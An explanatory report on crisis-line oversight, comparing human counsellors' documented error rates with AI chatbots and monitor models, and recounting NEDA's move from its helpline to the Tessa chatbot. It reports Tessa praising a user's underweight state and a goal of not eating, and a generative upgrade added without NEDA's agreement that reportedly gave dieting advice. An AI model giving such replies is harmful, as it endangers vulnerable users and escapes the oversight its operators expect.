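# What oversight is lost when AI replaces human staff in crisis support

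## How a crisis line is staffed and where errors are caught

A crisis line is a service that people can call, text or message when they are thinking about suicide or are in acute distress. Its counsellors are trained volunteers or paid workers. They listen, ask about suicide, help the person get through the next few hours and occasionally send emergency services. Each call, text exchange or web chat is called a contact. Most contacts are private conversations between two people, so crisis lines have developed ways for someone else to notice a counsellor's mistakes. They developed all of these arrangements around human staff. Software built on language models can now hold such a conversation by itself, which raises the question of which arrangements still work without a human counsellor.

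*National Suicide Prevention Lifeline Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline* (Gould, 2025) reports interviews with suicidal callers who had spoken to a human counsellor on the main US line. Nearly 98% thought the call had helped them, and 88.1% thought it had stopped them from killing themselves. These are the callers' own judgements, and they cannot show what would have happened without the call. Callers rated a call as more effective when they felt that the counsellor had connected with them, worked through the problem with them and attended to their safety. A supervisor or reviewer can listen for all three, which is part of what makes it possible to check a counsellor's work.

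### The 988 network

The US line is the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, which adopted its three-digit number in July 2022. *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026), by the health policy organisation KFF, reports 23.3 million contacts between then and March 2026, including 4.2 million texts. Since late 2025, monthly contacts have often approached or exceeded 700,000. Text has grown fastest. *Suicide Prevention* (2026), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, reports that text volume rose about 260% between July 2022 and September 2025, compared with 87% for calls.

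More than 200 independent centres answer these contacts, some belonging to states or local governments and others to private bodies. A non-profit administrator runs the routing system, sets clinical standards, provides training and checks quality across the network. Vibrant Emotional Health (2026) still described itself as the administrator in September 2026, in the last weeks of a five-year federal award worth $635.7 million. The Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA), a federal agency, oversees the whole network. Under SAMHSA's *Saving Lives in America* (2024), the federal quality plan for 988, the administrator can send fewer contacts to a centre that performs poorly or remove it from the network.

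These powers stop at the network's edge. By KFF's count, only about 200 of the country's 573 hotline centres belonged to it in 2024.

### One text contact, from queue to close

When somebody texts 988, the first replies are scripted. According to 988 Lifeline, the texter chooses a specialised service or continues to the main one, accepts the terms of service, fills in a short survey and then gets a "wait" message with optional questions. The Missouri Department of Mental Health states on its *Frequently Asked Questions* page that these automated replies are not AI-generated and that 988 conversations do not use AI.

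A text waits in a queue that all the centres in one state generally share, and any free counsellor there can take it. If nobody does within about five minutes, the system passes it to a national backup centre, where counsellors know less about local services. The system infers the state from the phone's area code, so a person who moved and kept their old number may reach counsellors far from home. SAMHSA plans to route texts by approximate location by April 2027.

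According to SAMHSA's *988 Frequently Asked Questions*, a counsellor who answers sees only a phone number on a call or an IP address on a web chat, with no other indication of who or where the person is. The counsellor has to learn everything else from the survey and the conversation.

The counsellor's first task is to connect with the person and find out whether they are safe now. 988 Lifeline's *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) requires counsellors to ask in every conversation whether the person has had thoughts of suicide in the past few days, including today, and whether they have done anything to harm themselves today. Counsellors can choose their own wording as long as it draws out the same information. The supplement to the policy, 988 Lifeline's *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024)*, suggests asking roughly five to seven messages into a text exchange.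 Some centres build the questions into their paperwork. Mental Health Minnesota's *988 Policies and Procedures* includes them in the data collection form, so a counsellor who skips one leaves a gap that a reader can see later.

If the texter has had thoughts of suicide, the counsellor carries out a safety assessment, which covers desire to die, intent, capability, and "buffers", meaning whatever holds the person back. If the texter has already done something to harm themselves, the counsellor must find out at once whether an attempt is in progress. The counsellor may also judge that the texter is at imminent risk, meaning they are likely to seriously harm or kill themselves very soon unless someone acts. The counsellor then looks for the least invasive way to make the person safe. The last resort is an emergency intervention without the person's agreement, in which the line asks police, an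 ambulance or another emergency service to go to them.

Most contacts don't get that far. The counsellor and the texter work out a safety plan, ideally in writing, that lists warning signs, ways of coping, distractions, people and professionals to turn to, and steps to make the surroundings safer. Before closing, the counsellor offers follow-up. 988 Lifeline's *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Minimum Standards for Crisis Contact Centers* requires centres to offer two further conversations to anyone who has had suicidal thoughts within the past 24 hours, the first 24 to 72 hours later, and to try at least three times to reach the person. The counsellor also completes a contact record, which the centre keeps for at least three years.

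The purpose of the procedure affects what counts as an error. Deconstructing Stigma's *Suicide Assessment and Intervention in Clinical Practice* describes a shift away from predicting outcomes and towards establishing immediate safety. The person may therefore still die even if the counsellor does everything well, as SAMHSA acknowledges in its plan. A counsellor may also forget to ask about suicide and do no harm because the texter was never at risk. Most checks look at what the counsellor did, because judging the work by deaths alone would blame counsellors who made no mistake and overlook mistakes that happened to do no harm.

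### Who is in a position to notice

The counsellor is the first check on the conversation and can follow up on an evasive answer or correct a clumsy reply. A colleague on the same shift may offer a second opinion, but the 988 Lifeline does not accept this as a substitute for a supervisor. Centres must have a supervisor available at all hours who has a regular managerial or training role and knows the current procedures for imminent risk. Supervisors can also watch text exchanges live. Later, a quality reviewer scores a small share of finished contacts against a standard form. The Lifeline's administrator sees patterns across centres, can request transcripts and recordings, and reviews the most serious incidents.

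| Step | What can go wrong | Who may notice during the contact | Who may notice afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queue | The texter gives up, or reaches a centre far from home | Administrator, from live data on the network; counsellor, if location comes up | Administrator |
| Question about suicide | The counsellor asks late, vaguely or not at all | Counsellor; supervisor who is watching | Quality reviewer |
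| Safety assessment | The counsellor misreads a hint or leaves out an element | Counsellor; colleague or supervisor, if asked | Quality reviewer |
| Emergency intervention | The line sends help needlessly, or fails to send it | Supervisor | Supervisor; administrator, if serious harm follows |
| Safety plan | The plan does not fit the person's life | Texter; counsellor | Quality reviewer; counsellor who follows up |
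| Follow-up | Nobody gets back in touch | Nobody, since the contact is over | Supervisor; texter, by complaining |

People further from the conversation see more contacts but less of each one, and they depend on those nearer to it. A colleague or supervisor whom the counsellor consults hears only about the doubts the counsellor had, but a supervisor who is watching the conversation can spot a problem the counsellor missed.

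In the order in which they come into play, the checks are:

1. Training and testing, before anyone takes a first contact.
2. The counsellor's own attention during the conversation.
3. Live monitoring, in which a supervisor watches contacts as they happen and can step in.
4. Escalation, which means passing a contact to someone with more skill or more authority to act, including the emergency services.
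5. Sampled review of finished contacts.
6. Complaints, incident reports, and the formal investigation that follows a sentinel event, meaning a death, serious harm or similar incident involving someone who contacted the line.

Other lines define good work differently. At Samaritans, one of the oldest in the United Kingdom, volunteers listen respectfully without judging or directing the caller. *Talk Time Differences Between Interregional and Intraregional Calls to a Crisis Helpline* (Turkington, Potts and colleagues, 2024) describes the service's single national queue, which sends each call to the next free volunteer rather than routing it locally. The paper's data cover 25.2 million calls and 187 branches from 2015 to 2018. Steering a caller towards a plan goes against the Samaritans model, but a 988 counsellor is expected to reach a plan with a suicidal texter. Reviewers who used one service's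 form to assess the other would misjudge its work, and so would an AI system trained to satisfy that form.

### Four degrees of automation

The usual argument for automation is a lack of staff. *AI can be a first line of defense in fielding 988 calls* (2022), an opinion piece in Route Fifty, proposed AI as the first responder in the month 988 launched, when hundreds of positions were reportedly unfilled. In a 2025 survey that KFF cites, about three in four call centres still reported a staff shortage. But some ways of using AI keep far more human oversight than others.

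The mildest use of AI is to score contacts or assist a human counsellor, who still conducts the whole conversation. A participant writing on behalf of Crisis Text Line, a US text service, said in Crisis Now's *Crisis Jam Chat Transcript* (2023) that the service had used machine learning "for many years" to move the texters at highest risk to the front of its queue. All six checks remain in place, though a texter whom the software scores too low waits longer. The 988 network's minimum standards forbid its centres from managing their load through triage based on risk.

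In the next arrangement, AI software converses with the person until a counsellor is free. No counsellor is following the conversation in the opening minutes, when a texter may reveal the most urgent fact. Either somebody has to read that part of the exchange, or the software has to detect what matters in it and call for help.

An AI agent is software that converses with the person seeking help without a human writing or approving each reply. It may have staff on call, typically alerted by a monitor model, a second AI system that reads the conversation and flags risk or error. A staff member can then step in, ideally by warm transfer, in which the agent stays in the conversation until the staff member has taken over. In practice, staff see little beyond what the monitor model flags.

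The last arrangement is an AI agent with no human behind it. It can still signpost, which means giving the person a number or link to use on their own, but nobody at the service learns whether they use it.

Neither kind of agent may answer 988 contacts, because SAMHSA's plan says centres "must use trained, live crisis counselors to answer 988 contacts." It is less clear whether AI may interact with people waiting in the queue, since a contact counts as answered under the plan only once a counsellor engages with it.

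Much of the change has happened outside crisis lines, as people disclose suicidal thoughts to general-purpose chatbots that nobody set up as crisis services. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* reports OpenAI's October 2025 estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people a week, had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. That is more than seven times the number of contacts handled by the whole 988 network, which receives 700,000 a month, or about 160,000 a week. The comparison is rough, because ChatGPT's users live all over the world and many 988 contacts are not about suicide.

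In the same month, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that an update to ChatGPT's default model had cut responses that fell short of the company's desired behaviour by 65–80%. If 1% of those 1.2 million people still received a poor reply, that would be 12,000 people every week.

OpenAI has since added some human review to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* explains that adult users can name one trusted person in their settings. If automated monitoring detects a serious safety concern, a small team of trained reviewers looks at the situation and may alert that person. This is a limited form of having humans on call, since it works only if the user chose a contact beforehand and the contact accepted the invitation within a week. Chatterjee (2026), in *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis*, reported for NPR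 that someone already in crisis may find the setup difficult.

### Measuring what a check misses

Sensitivity and specificity describe how well a detector works, whether it is a monitor model or a supervisor. Sensitivity is the share of true cases it flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases it leaves unflagged. If 40 of 1,000 contacts need urgent attention, a monitor model that flags 36 of them has a sensitivity of 90%. If it also leaves 864 of the other 960 unflagged, its specificity is 90% too. Staff then receive 132 flags, of which 96 are false alarms, and the model misses four urgent contacts.

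Lowering the threshold for a flag catches more true cases but also raises more false alarms, which somebody has to read. OpenAI admitted in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT had sometimes let through content it should have blocked, usually because a classifier had underestimated the severity, and said it was adjusting the thresholds.

Neither number measures whether mistakes keep affecting the same kind of person. A correlated error is a mistake that one system repeats with everyone in a similar situation, whereas many individuals would have made different mistakes. Suppose 200 texters in a month use the same veiled phrase for suicidal intent. If 5% of counsellors don't recognise it, about ten of those texters will reach a counsellor who misses it. An AI agent that doesn't recognise the phrase may miss all 200, although a single correction could then fix the problem for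 everyone.

A second review also catches fewer errors when it tends to make the same mistakes as the first. Suppose a first reader, human or machine, misses 5% of 10,000 disclosures, or 500. A second reader who also misses 5%, but whose mistakes are unrelated to the first reader's, would catch 475 of those and leave 25. A monitor model built on the same language model as the agent could, in the worst case, miss all 500.

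## How often human counsellors err, according to monitored calls

Much of what researchers know about counsellors' mistakes comes from silent monitoring, in which a trained observer listens to calls without being heard and rates them on a fixed form. Human counsellors forget questions and misread callers, so comparing an AI agent with an ideal counsellor would exaggerate what a service loses by using the AI. Monitored calls give a more realistic baseline, though some of the data are old.

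### How silent monitoring works

*RAND's Silent Monitoring Protocol for Assessing Suicide Crisis Line Call Content*, by Jaycox, Ramchand and colleagues, contains the complete form that RAND, a US research institute, used at crisis lines in California. The observer first notes what the caller is struggling with, then records whether the caller is thinking about suicide now, has thought about it before and has ever made an attempt. For each answer, the observer marks whether the counsellor asked for it or the caller volunteered it, and whether the counsellor followed up with at least one more question. If the caller was at imminent risk at any point, the observer notes whether the centre sent help or the conversation reduced the danger enough to make that unnecessary.

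The observer rates twelve aspects of the counsellor's manner, such as showing empathy, preaching or falling asleep, on a four-point scale from "not at all" to "a lot". The observer also rates the caller's distress at the start and end of the call, then judges rapport, problem-solving and referrals overall.

Such ratings are only useful if different observers score the same call similarly. RAND had two observers rate the same 18 calls. They agreed about current suicidal thoughts in 80% of the calls and about past attempts in 94%, but about the quality of the rapport in only half. For the finer scales, Jaycox and colleagues calculated an intraclass correlation, which is near 1 when two observers' scores match closely and near 0 when they match no better than chance. It was 0.92 for the caller's distress at the start of the call and 0.37 for whether the counsellor was respectful. With only 18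 calls, a single disagreement changes the percentage by almost six points, and RAND refined its instructions afterwards. Still, findings that counsellors skipped a question are probably more reliable than findings that they lacked warmth.

Observers also miss some of the hardest conversations. RAND's observers did not listen if the caller was under 18, did not speak English, refused to be monitored, or was too intoxicated or confused to consent. Counsellors could also opt out. Those who took part knew that somebody might be listening, which tends to make people more careful. Ordinary practice may therefore be somewhat worse than what observers heard.

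Silent monitoring for research also works as a safety check for the calls in the sample. RAND's observers could contact the centre if a caller was still at imminent risk when the call ended, and the form has a space for recording whether this prompted the centre to send help.

### What observers heard on the national line

For *Comparing models of helper behavior to actual practice in telephone crisis intervention*, Mishara, Chagnon and colleagues (2007) monitored 2,611 calls to 14 centres in the 1-800-SUICIDE network, a forerunner of the 988 Lifeline. The figures on callers' outcomes cover 1,431 crisis calls between August 2003 and May 2004. Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner (2020) summarise these outcome figures in their systematic review, *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*.

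In 50.5% of those calls, or about 723, the counsellor did not ask about suicidal thoughts, even though the line's number spelled "suicide". According to the research summary by Jaycox and colleagues, counsellors did not ask 46% of the callers who reported suicidal thoughts whether they had a plan, and did not ask most of them about earlier attempts.

Counsellors also fell below the researchers' minimum standard in 15.6% of calls, or about 223, for reasons including a lack of empathy or respect and a poor opening. In four calls, the counsellor told the caller to go ahead and die. In two others, the counsellor did not start an emergency intervention for a caller at imminent risk, so the research team did. Without the study, nobody outside those two calls would have known that the caller needed help.

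Despite these failures, observers heard good initial rapport in 81% of calls. The quality of help varied greatly between centres, and callers' outcomes varied with it. The network-wide average therefore describes few centres accurately, and callers have no practical way to choose a better centre.

A companion paper by the same team examined which counsellor behaviours were linked to better results. Callers' mood improved more when the counsellor was supportive and made good contact. Empathy, respect and working through the problem together were also linked to better call ratings and fewer hang-ups. Active listening techniques, such as reflecting the caller's words back, made no measurable difference. This matters when comparing counsellors with language models, which can easily restate a person's feelings indefinitely.

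The researchers did not assign counsellors to behave in particular ways, so cause and effect could run in either direction, since it is easier to be warm towards a caller who is already calming down. The same observers rated both the counsellor and the caller, and an observer who liked how a counsellor worked may have been more likely to hear the caller improve. On average, callers improved during the call, but many individual measures did not change significantly.

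### The rule to ask every caller

The counsellors in that study broke no network-wide rule by leaving the question out, because the national network's standard dates from April 2007, about three years after the monitoring ended. That standard called for counsellors to ask every caller at least three questions, unless the caller had already volunteered the answer: whether they were thinking about suicide now, whether they had thought about it in the past two months, and whether they had ever attempted it. The current 988 policy has different questions, but they also apply to every contact.

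Evidence from the same period suggests that counsellors should ask about suicidal thoughts even when somebody has called about a divorce or an eviction, though they might find the question unnecessary or even jarring. In *An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 1*, Kalafat, Gould and colleagues (2007) studied 1,617 callers whom counsellors at eight centres had classed as being in crisis but not suicidal. Interviewers reached 801 of them within about three weeks, and nearly 12% (some 94 people) said they had had suicidal thoughts during the call or since. Some of those thoughts will have begun after the call, so this is not a count of missed cases, but it does show that a caller who does not seem suicidal may be, or may soon become so.

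The evaluations published in 2007 also found that centres responded unevenly to callers in the greatest danger. In *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline*, Gould, Lake and colleagues (2016) note that eight centres started an emergency rescue in only 37.9% of cases where the caller had already acted on suicidal thoughts. They say such findings showed the need for a clear policy on imminent risk.

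RAND's monitoring gives some idea of how well counsellors followed the 2007 rule. *Characteristics and Proximal Outcomes of Calls Made to Suicide Crisis Hotlines* (Ramchand, Jaycox and colleagues, 2016) covers 241 calls that observers monitored at ten Californian centres in the spring and summer of 2014. Only some of the centres belonged to the national network. The table gives the share of calls in which counsellors asked each question, as Hoffberg and colleagues report it.

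| Question | Network centres | Other centres |
|---|---|---|
| Is the caller thinking about suicide now? | 77% | 52% |
| Has the caller thought about suicide recently? | 31% | 16% |
| Has the caller ever attempted suicide? | 27% | 10% |

Seven years after the standard, network centres still failed to ask the most basic question in nearly a quarter of calls. At most 27% of their calls included all three questions. Some callers may have volunteered the information, which the standard allowed for, so the true rate of non-compliance could be lower. Network centres did clearly better than the others. The rule may partly explain this, but centres that join a national network may also be better run to begin with.

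The ten centres also differed in other ways. Observers judged 3% of callers to be at risk of suicide at one centre and 57% at another, although callers everywhere raised similar concerns. Counsellors may account for part of that gap, because observers could only notice a risk if the caller or counsellor brought it up. Counsellors put callers on hold in an average of 7% of calls, but in 26% at one centre.

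Some of the variation between centres is due to chance, since RAND monitored only about 24 calls per centre. Callers' distress fell in 43% of calls on average, ranging from 28% to 64% between centres. If ten centres all had a true rate of 43%, samples of that size would typically range from about 27% to 59%, so chance could explain most of the spread. The difference between 3% and 57% is far too large to be explained by chance. Ramchand and colleagues concluded that accrediting bodies and funders should require centres to monitor calls continuously, which would also solve the problem of small samples.

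More recently, Gould interviewed suicidal callers from 2020 and 2021, who gave their counsellors an average of 9.57 out of 12 for assessing and managing safety. One of the four items in that score was whether the counsellor had helped them explore and share any thoughts of suicide. But counsellors had identified these callers as suicidal through their own risk assessments, so the study could not have included anyone who wasn't asked about suicide and didn't mention it. The score therefore doesn't measure how often counsellors skip the question, and it predates the 2024 policy. RAND's 77% is a more direct measure, but it comes from one state, eight years before the launch of 988.

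Asking required questions is probably the easiest part of the human baseline for software to beat. Counsellors never asked 46% of suicidal callers about a plan. A developer can make an AI agent ask in every conversation, and the agent will not skip the question because it is tired or embarrassed. Deciding what to do with the caller's answer is a harder problem.

### Volunteers, professionals and experience

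In a 2016 study summarised by Hoffberg and colleagues, Mishara and another team monitored 1,206 calls to suicide prevention centres in Quebec. They found no significant difference in outcomes between callers who spoke to paid professionals and those who spoke to volunteers, so a service may not be able to correct much of the unevenness by changing whom it hires.

Experienced counsellors did better, mainly because fewer of their callers got worse. The caller's suicidal urgency rose during 5.4% of calls taken by counsellors with more than 140 hours on the phones, compared with 12.2% for those with less. (Urgency is measured on a seven-point scale that runs from thinking about suicide without a plan to having decided to act within 24 hours.) Urgency fell during 16.8% of the experienced group's calls and 14.7% of the other group's, a much smaller difference. A volunteer who works one four-hour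 shift a week needs 35 weeks to reach 140 hours.

This doesn't prove that practice makes counsellors better. People who find the work difficult may leave before reaching 140 hours, so the experienced group may consist of those who were good at it from the start. The evidence on what happened after the calls is even weaker, because the researchers had follow-up data for only 8.7% of the sample, or about 105 people. In that data, callers kept to their safety agreement 50.1% of the time if they had spoken to an experienced counsellor, compared with 31.1% for the other callers.

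In Quebec, callers' ratings on the urgency scale stayed the same in 76% of calls, fell in 16% and rose in 7.8%. Many callers would have started low on the scale, with little room to improve, but the figures still count against the idea that a typical call turns a person away from suicide.

### Whether lines help despite the errors

A crisis line can make many mistakes and still do a lot of good. Many studies suggest that crisis lines help, but most are weakly designed. Hoffberg and colleagues screened 757 studies published up to May 2018 and found 33 that measured effectiveness. They rated about 80% of those at high risk of bias and only one at low risk.

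The most common approach is to compare callers at the beginning and end of a call. Researchers usually find less distress at the end, and often less suicidal thinking. But people tend to call when they feel at their worst, and many would have felt somewhat better an hour later anyway. Only a comparison group can separate the effect of the call from the passage of time, and a crisis line can hardly leave half its calls unanswered to create one. Two of the 33 studies were randomised trials, but one tested a form of counsellor training and the other compared support programmes for the relatives and friends of suicidal men, so neither compared calling with not calling.

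Following callers for longer is difficult in a different way, because many can't be reached again. *An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 2* (Gould, Kalafat and colleagues, 2007) assessed 1,085 suicidal callers but reached only 380 of them (35%) in the following weeks, so how the other 65% were doing is unknown. Among those reached, hopelessness and psychological pain had continued to fall since the call, but intent to die had not fallen further, and 43.2% had had suicidal thoughts again.

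Deaths are easier to trace but harder to interpret. The one study with a low risk of bias matched older users of a Hong Kong helpline with coroners' records from 2012 to 2015. The suicide rate was 86.3 per 100,000 among male users, compared with 32.6 among older men in general, and the ratio was about the same for women. This difference does not show that the helpline harmed people, because those who use a helpline are in more danger to start with. For the same reason, a service will learn little about its counsellors by comparing its callers' death rate with the general population's.

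There is less research on chat and text than on phone calls, although AI agents could most easily take over chat and text. Hoffberg and colleagues found three studies of chat and none of text. In one of them, raters who read 526 Dutch chats from 2013 judged that 20.2% of users felt better by the end and that 33.1% did not seem to. More research has been done since. In *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, Spahn, Spangenberg and colleagues (2026) reviewed 24 studies, including nine of phone lines and seven of text-based services. Almost all of these 16 studies pointed to short-term reductions in distress or suicidal thoughts. The exception was a study of a moderated peer-to-peer forum. As is usual in a scoping review, they did not grade the quality of the studies, so it is unclear how reliable these largely consistent findings are.

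### What callers can and cannot report

Gould's interviews with 437 suicidal callers are stronger evidence than the usual survey at the end of a call. The callers had contacted twelve centres chosen to represent the network by size and region, and the interviewers did not work for those centres. The interviews took place 13 days after the call on average, when any relief at having talked to someone would have had time to fade. Nearly all the callers thought the call had helped, but 40.8% had thought about killing themselves since the call, as had 51.6% of those who had been extremely likely to act when they called.

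The study recruited callers in a way that favours good results. Counsellors chose whom to ask and did so at the end of the call, which left out anyone who had already hung up. They did not ask callers who needed emergency services. Of the 1,169 callers they asked, 77% agreed to be contacted. The researchers then selected 620 eligible callers, of whom 437 completed an interview, for a combined response rate of about 54%. SAMHSA funded the work through the line's administrator.

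Only three of the callers, or 0.7%, said the call had made things a little worse, and none said a lot worse. By contrast, 15.6% of calls fell below the minimum standard when observers listened in 2003 and 2004. The line may well have improved in the intervening years, but the two methods also detect different things. Callers are the best judges of whether the counsellor seemed to care. However, they usually don't know which questions the counsellor was supposed to ask, and may be grateful for a kind conversation in which the counsellor never found out how much danger they were in.

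Counsellors' own notes have a similar gap, since counsellors can't record a hint they missed. Observers who listened to the calls found that counsellors skipped the question in half of them. An AI agent's operator that relied on user ratings alone would lose the kind of evidence that exposed the failures of human staff.

### Suicide deaths after the launch of 988

RAND's *Suicide Prevention Hotlines in California* notes that no empirical study had shown that hotlines reduce a community's suicide rate. In April 2026, Patel, Liu and Jena published a research letter in the medical journal *JAMA* that came closer to showing such an effect than earlier work had.

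AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026) reports that 35,529 people aged 15 to 34 died by suicide between July 2022, when 988 launched, and December 2024. A projection of the earlier trend, based on deaths from 1999 onwards, was 39,901. The actual number was 4,372 lower, a difference of 11.0% (95% confidence interval 8.7% to 13.1%). England, which made no comparable change to its crisis lines, saw no similar fall among young people. US cancer deaths, which a crisis line should not affect, did not depart significantly from their own trend. Leaving the pandemic years out of the projection did not change the result.

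Young people's suicide deaths were 18.2% below the projection in the ten states where answered calls rose most (by 146.2%), and 10.6% below it in the ten where they rose least (by 23.6%). We would expect this difference if the 988 hotline saved lives. But Michiko Ueda-Ballmer, a mental health policy researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Young adult suicide rates dropped after U.S. launched 988 hotline*, points out that states with high uptake may also be investing more in suicide prevention generally.

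The size of the fall in the low-uptake states also suggests that much of the national decline may have had causes other than additional phone calls. A straight line through the two groups of states implies that deaths would have been about 9% below the projection even in a state where calls had not risen at all. This estimate is crude because it rests on only two points and ignores texts and chats.

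The choice of age group also matters, because researchers who look at several groups are more likely to find a striking result in one of them by chance. Patel told the Harvard Gazette, in *Simpler is better when it comes to saving lives* (2026), that the effect looked slight when the team first examined all ages together, and that the larger decline appeared when they broke the figures down. But the team had good reason to look at the young, who took up 988 the most, and the confidence interval is narrow. Adults of 65 and over, who are less likely to use the line, saw a smaller decline of 4.5%, which could reflect a modest benefit to them or a general improvement unrelated to 988.

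The letter makes it more plausible that a large, well-funded crisis line prevents deaths, but it doesn't establish how many. It has little bearing on how often counsellors err, because a call counts as answered even if the counsellor forgot to ask about suicide. The result also isn't evidence for AI services, since the expansion paid for more people to answer the phone.

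## What happened when helplines put chatbots in front of callers

Services often can't hire counsellors as fast as demand grows. South Korea's suicide prevention line, 109, received an average of 1,118 calls a day in the first quarter of 2026, and its counsellors handled 532 of them. According to Asia Business Daily's *Not Missing a Single Call*, the government merged several hotlines into one memorable number in January 2024, and calls rose by more than 46% that year. Te Hiringa Mahara's *Telehealth review highlights urgent need to strengthen crisis support* (2026) reports that an independent review in New Zealand found that around half of callers to the country's mental health and addiction lines do not get through. Most 988 call centres in the United States also report staff shortages.

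The best-documented attempt to move a helpline's users to a chatbot also began with a backlog. In 2023, the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US non-profit, could not respond immediately to 46% of the people who first contacted its helpline, and replies to messages could take 6 to 11 days. This failure was milder than that of South Korea's 109 line, which disconnected nearly half of its calls, because NEDA's users could still expect an answer eventually.

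### The argument from unmet demand

A person who can't get through receives no sympathy, no question about suicide and no safety plan. An AI system that offered any of these passably would be better than nothing, even if a good counsellor would do better. Supporters of automation can add that human counsellors often skip the question about suicide.

This is a good argument for using AI to answer contacts that would otherwise go unanswered, but a much weaker one for replacing the staff. Suppose 1,000 people contact a helpline that answers 540 of them promptly, roughly NEDA's rate, and that each prompt human answer counts as one unit of help and every other contact as zero. An AI agent that takes only the other 460 contacts improves the total if it does any good on average. If it takes all 1,000, it replaces 540 units of human help, so it has to be at least 54% as helpful as a counsellor to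 break even. For the 109 helpline, the threshold would be about 48%. NEDA's actual threshold was higher than 54%, because a late reply is worth more than nothing.

An average can also hide serious harm. An agent that slightly comforts most people but gives dangerous advice to a few may pass this test, and a service could still reasonably refuse to use it.

In WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*, NEDA volunteer Faith Fischetti suggests pairing a human-run helpline with a chatbot that screens people around the clock and sends them to a crisis hotline if necessary.

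The size of the gap also depends on what governments are willing to pay for. South Korea is adding 97 counsellors to the 103 it had. Those 103 could take at most 580 calls a day, so 200 should manage about 1,126, just above current demand. Some callers would still have to wait, because 63.5% of demand comes between 4 p.m. and 3 a.m. The government also planned to introduce AI in November 2026 to help counsellors write their reports, and it expects each report to take 5 minutes instead of 20. At 532 calls a day, that would free 133 hours a day, or more than 16 eight-hour shifts. If that forecast is right, AI can reduce a backlog while callers still talk to a human counsellor.

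Money is part of the problem in New Zealand too. Lifeline Aotearoa's *Telehealth review highlights funding challenges for Lifeline* (2026) attributes the service's reduced hours and answer rates to funding pressure. Its suicide prevention line depended on public donations and its parent charity for close to a decade, until the government made an interim contribution in July 2026. So far, both countries have funded more counsellors while bringing in AI, which doesn't support the concern that a chatbot would let governments put off paying for staff.

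### How NEDA closed its helpline

NEDA had run its helpline by phone and online for more than 20 years, and nearly 70,000 people used it in 2022. KFF Health News' *What Does a Chatbot Know About Eating Disorders?* reports NEDA's staffing figures of five or six paid staff, two supervisors and 90 to 165 volunteers at any given time. Many volunteers had recovered from eating disorders.

NEDA regarded the helpline as a source of information and referrals, not as a crisis line. People in crisis contacted it anyway, especially after the pandemic began, when contacts more than doubled. One volunteer, a college student, remembered a suicidal girl who said she was 11 and whose parents had told her they didn't believe in eating disorders.

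On 27 March 2023, the helpline's staff notified NEDA that their vote to form a union had been certified. Four days later, NEDA told them on a call that they would lose their jobs in June. In a recording of the call, NEDA's board chair describes winding down the helpline "with a transition to Tessa", a chatbot already on NEDA's website.

NEDA denied that the union had anything to do with the closure, citing the long waits and its legal obligations. Managers told volunteers that NEDA now had a legal duty to report self-harm, suicidality and child abuse, and that this was raising its insurance premiums. A vice president said that the volunteers had no crisis training and that people in crisis should contact services such as 988. These are serious reasons for an overstretched charity to close a helpline, though the timing understandably made the staff suspicious.

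NEDA also denied that Tessa was a replacement. Its chief executive, Liz Thompson, told VentureBeat that this was "simply not true" and that NEDA had been considering the closure for three years. In June, she said people had confused two separate decisions. Her account is hard to reconcile with the recorded call, or with her email to volunteers the same day, which announced a pivot to "AI-assisted technology" and named Tessa. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, the psychologist whose team created Tessa, never presented it as a substitute for the helpline. She told NPR it was a tool for learning strategies and could not offer the listening ear that the helpline perhaps had.

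### What Tessa's developers had already found

Fitzsimmons-Craft's team at Washington University in St. Louis built Tessa with money NEDA provided in 2018. Tessa led users through a course on body image, replying with text the researchers had written in advance. In a small trial, concerns about weight and shape fell more among college students who used Tessa than in a control group, three and six months later.

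But the team had designed the course to prevent eating disorders in women aged 18 to 30, and its trial excluded anyone who screened positive for one. The researchers gave those people information about other help, including NEDA's helpline. The trial therefore provided little evidence of how Tessa would affect someone who already had an eating disorder, and it relied on the human-staffed helpline that NEDA later closed.

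The team also published an account of Tessa's mistakes, *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022), based on 52,129 comments that 2,409 people sent between September 2019 and May 2020. The most worrying errors came from praise that the researchers had written without knowing what users would say. Tessa asked users when they had felt best about their bodies, and congratulated one who described being underweight. It also praised a user who, when asked for a healthy eating goal, gave the goal of not eating.

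The researchers replaced that praise with neutral thanks. They acknowledge that the new reply still didn't address a user's statement that she intended not to eat, which a volunteer could have asked her about.

Tessa's crisis module responded to keywords and activated nine times during the study. In one case, a user wrote that she was only hurting herself by talking negatively about her body. The module asked whether she had thought about taking her life, she said no, and the conversation kept repeating itself until she left. The team kept the module switched on in case it caught a real crisis.

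These errors came from a scripted chatbot in 2019 and 2020. Current language models are far better at understanding such remarks, but the way the team found the errors is still relevant. Seven reviewers read the transcripts at least once a month and brought anything that looked wrong to a team meeting. After making many changes, the team reviewed another 26,305 lines of users' comments from March 2020 onwards and found only a few minor errors.

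The reviewers got through about 157,000 messages, counting Tessa's own, in at most 60 hours, or less than 1.4 seconds per message. They could read this fast partly because the messages were short and they already knew Tessa's script. Knowing the script meant they had to check only whether each reply fitted the user's comment, not whether it was safe. With a chatbot that writes new text for each user, reviewers have to check both, so the same work would take much longer.

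### The upgrade and the dieting advice

Tessa had been on NEDA's website since February 2022. That year, Cass, the company that hosted it, added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI, which let Tessa give answers that nobody had written or approved. Cass's founder, Michiel Rauws, said NEDA's contract covered the change. According to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), Thompson replied that Cass had never told NEDA about the change and that NEDA would not have agreed to it.

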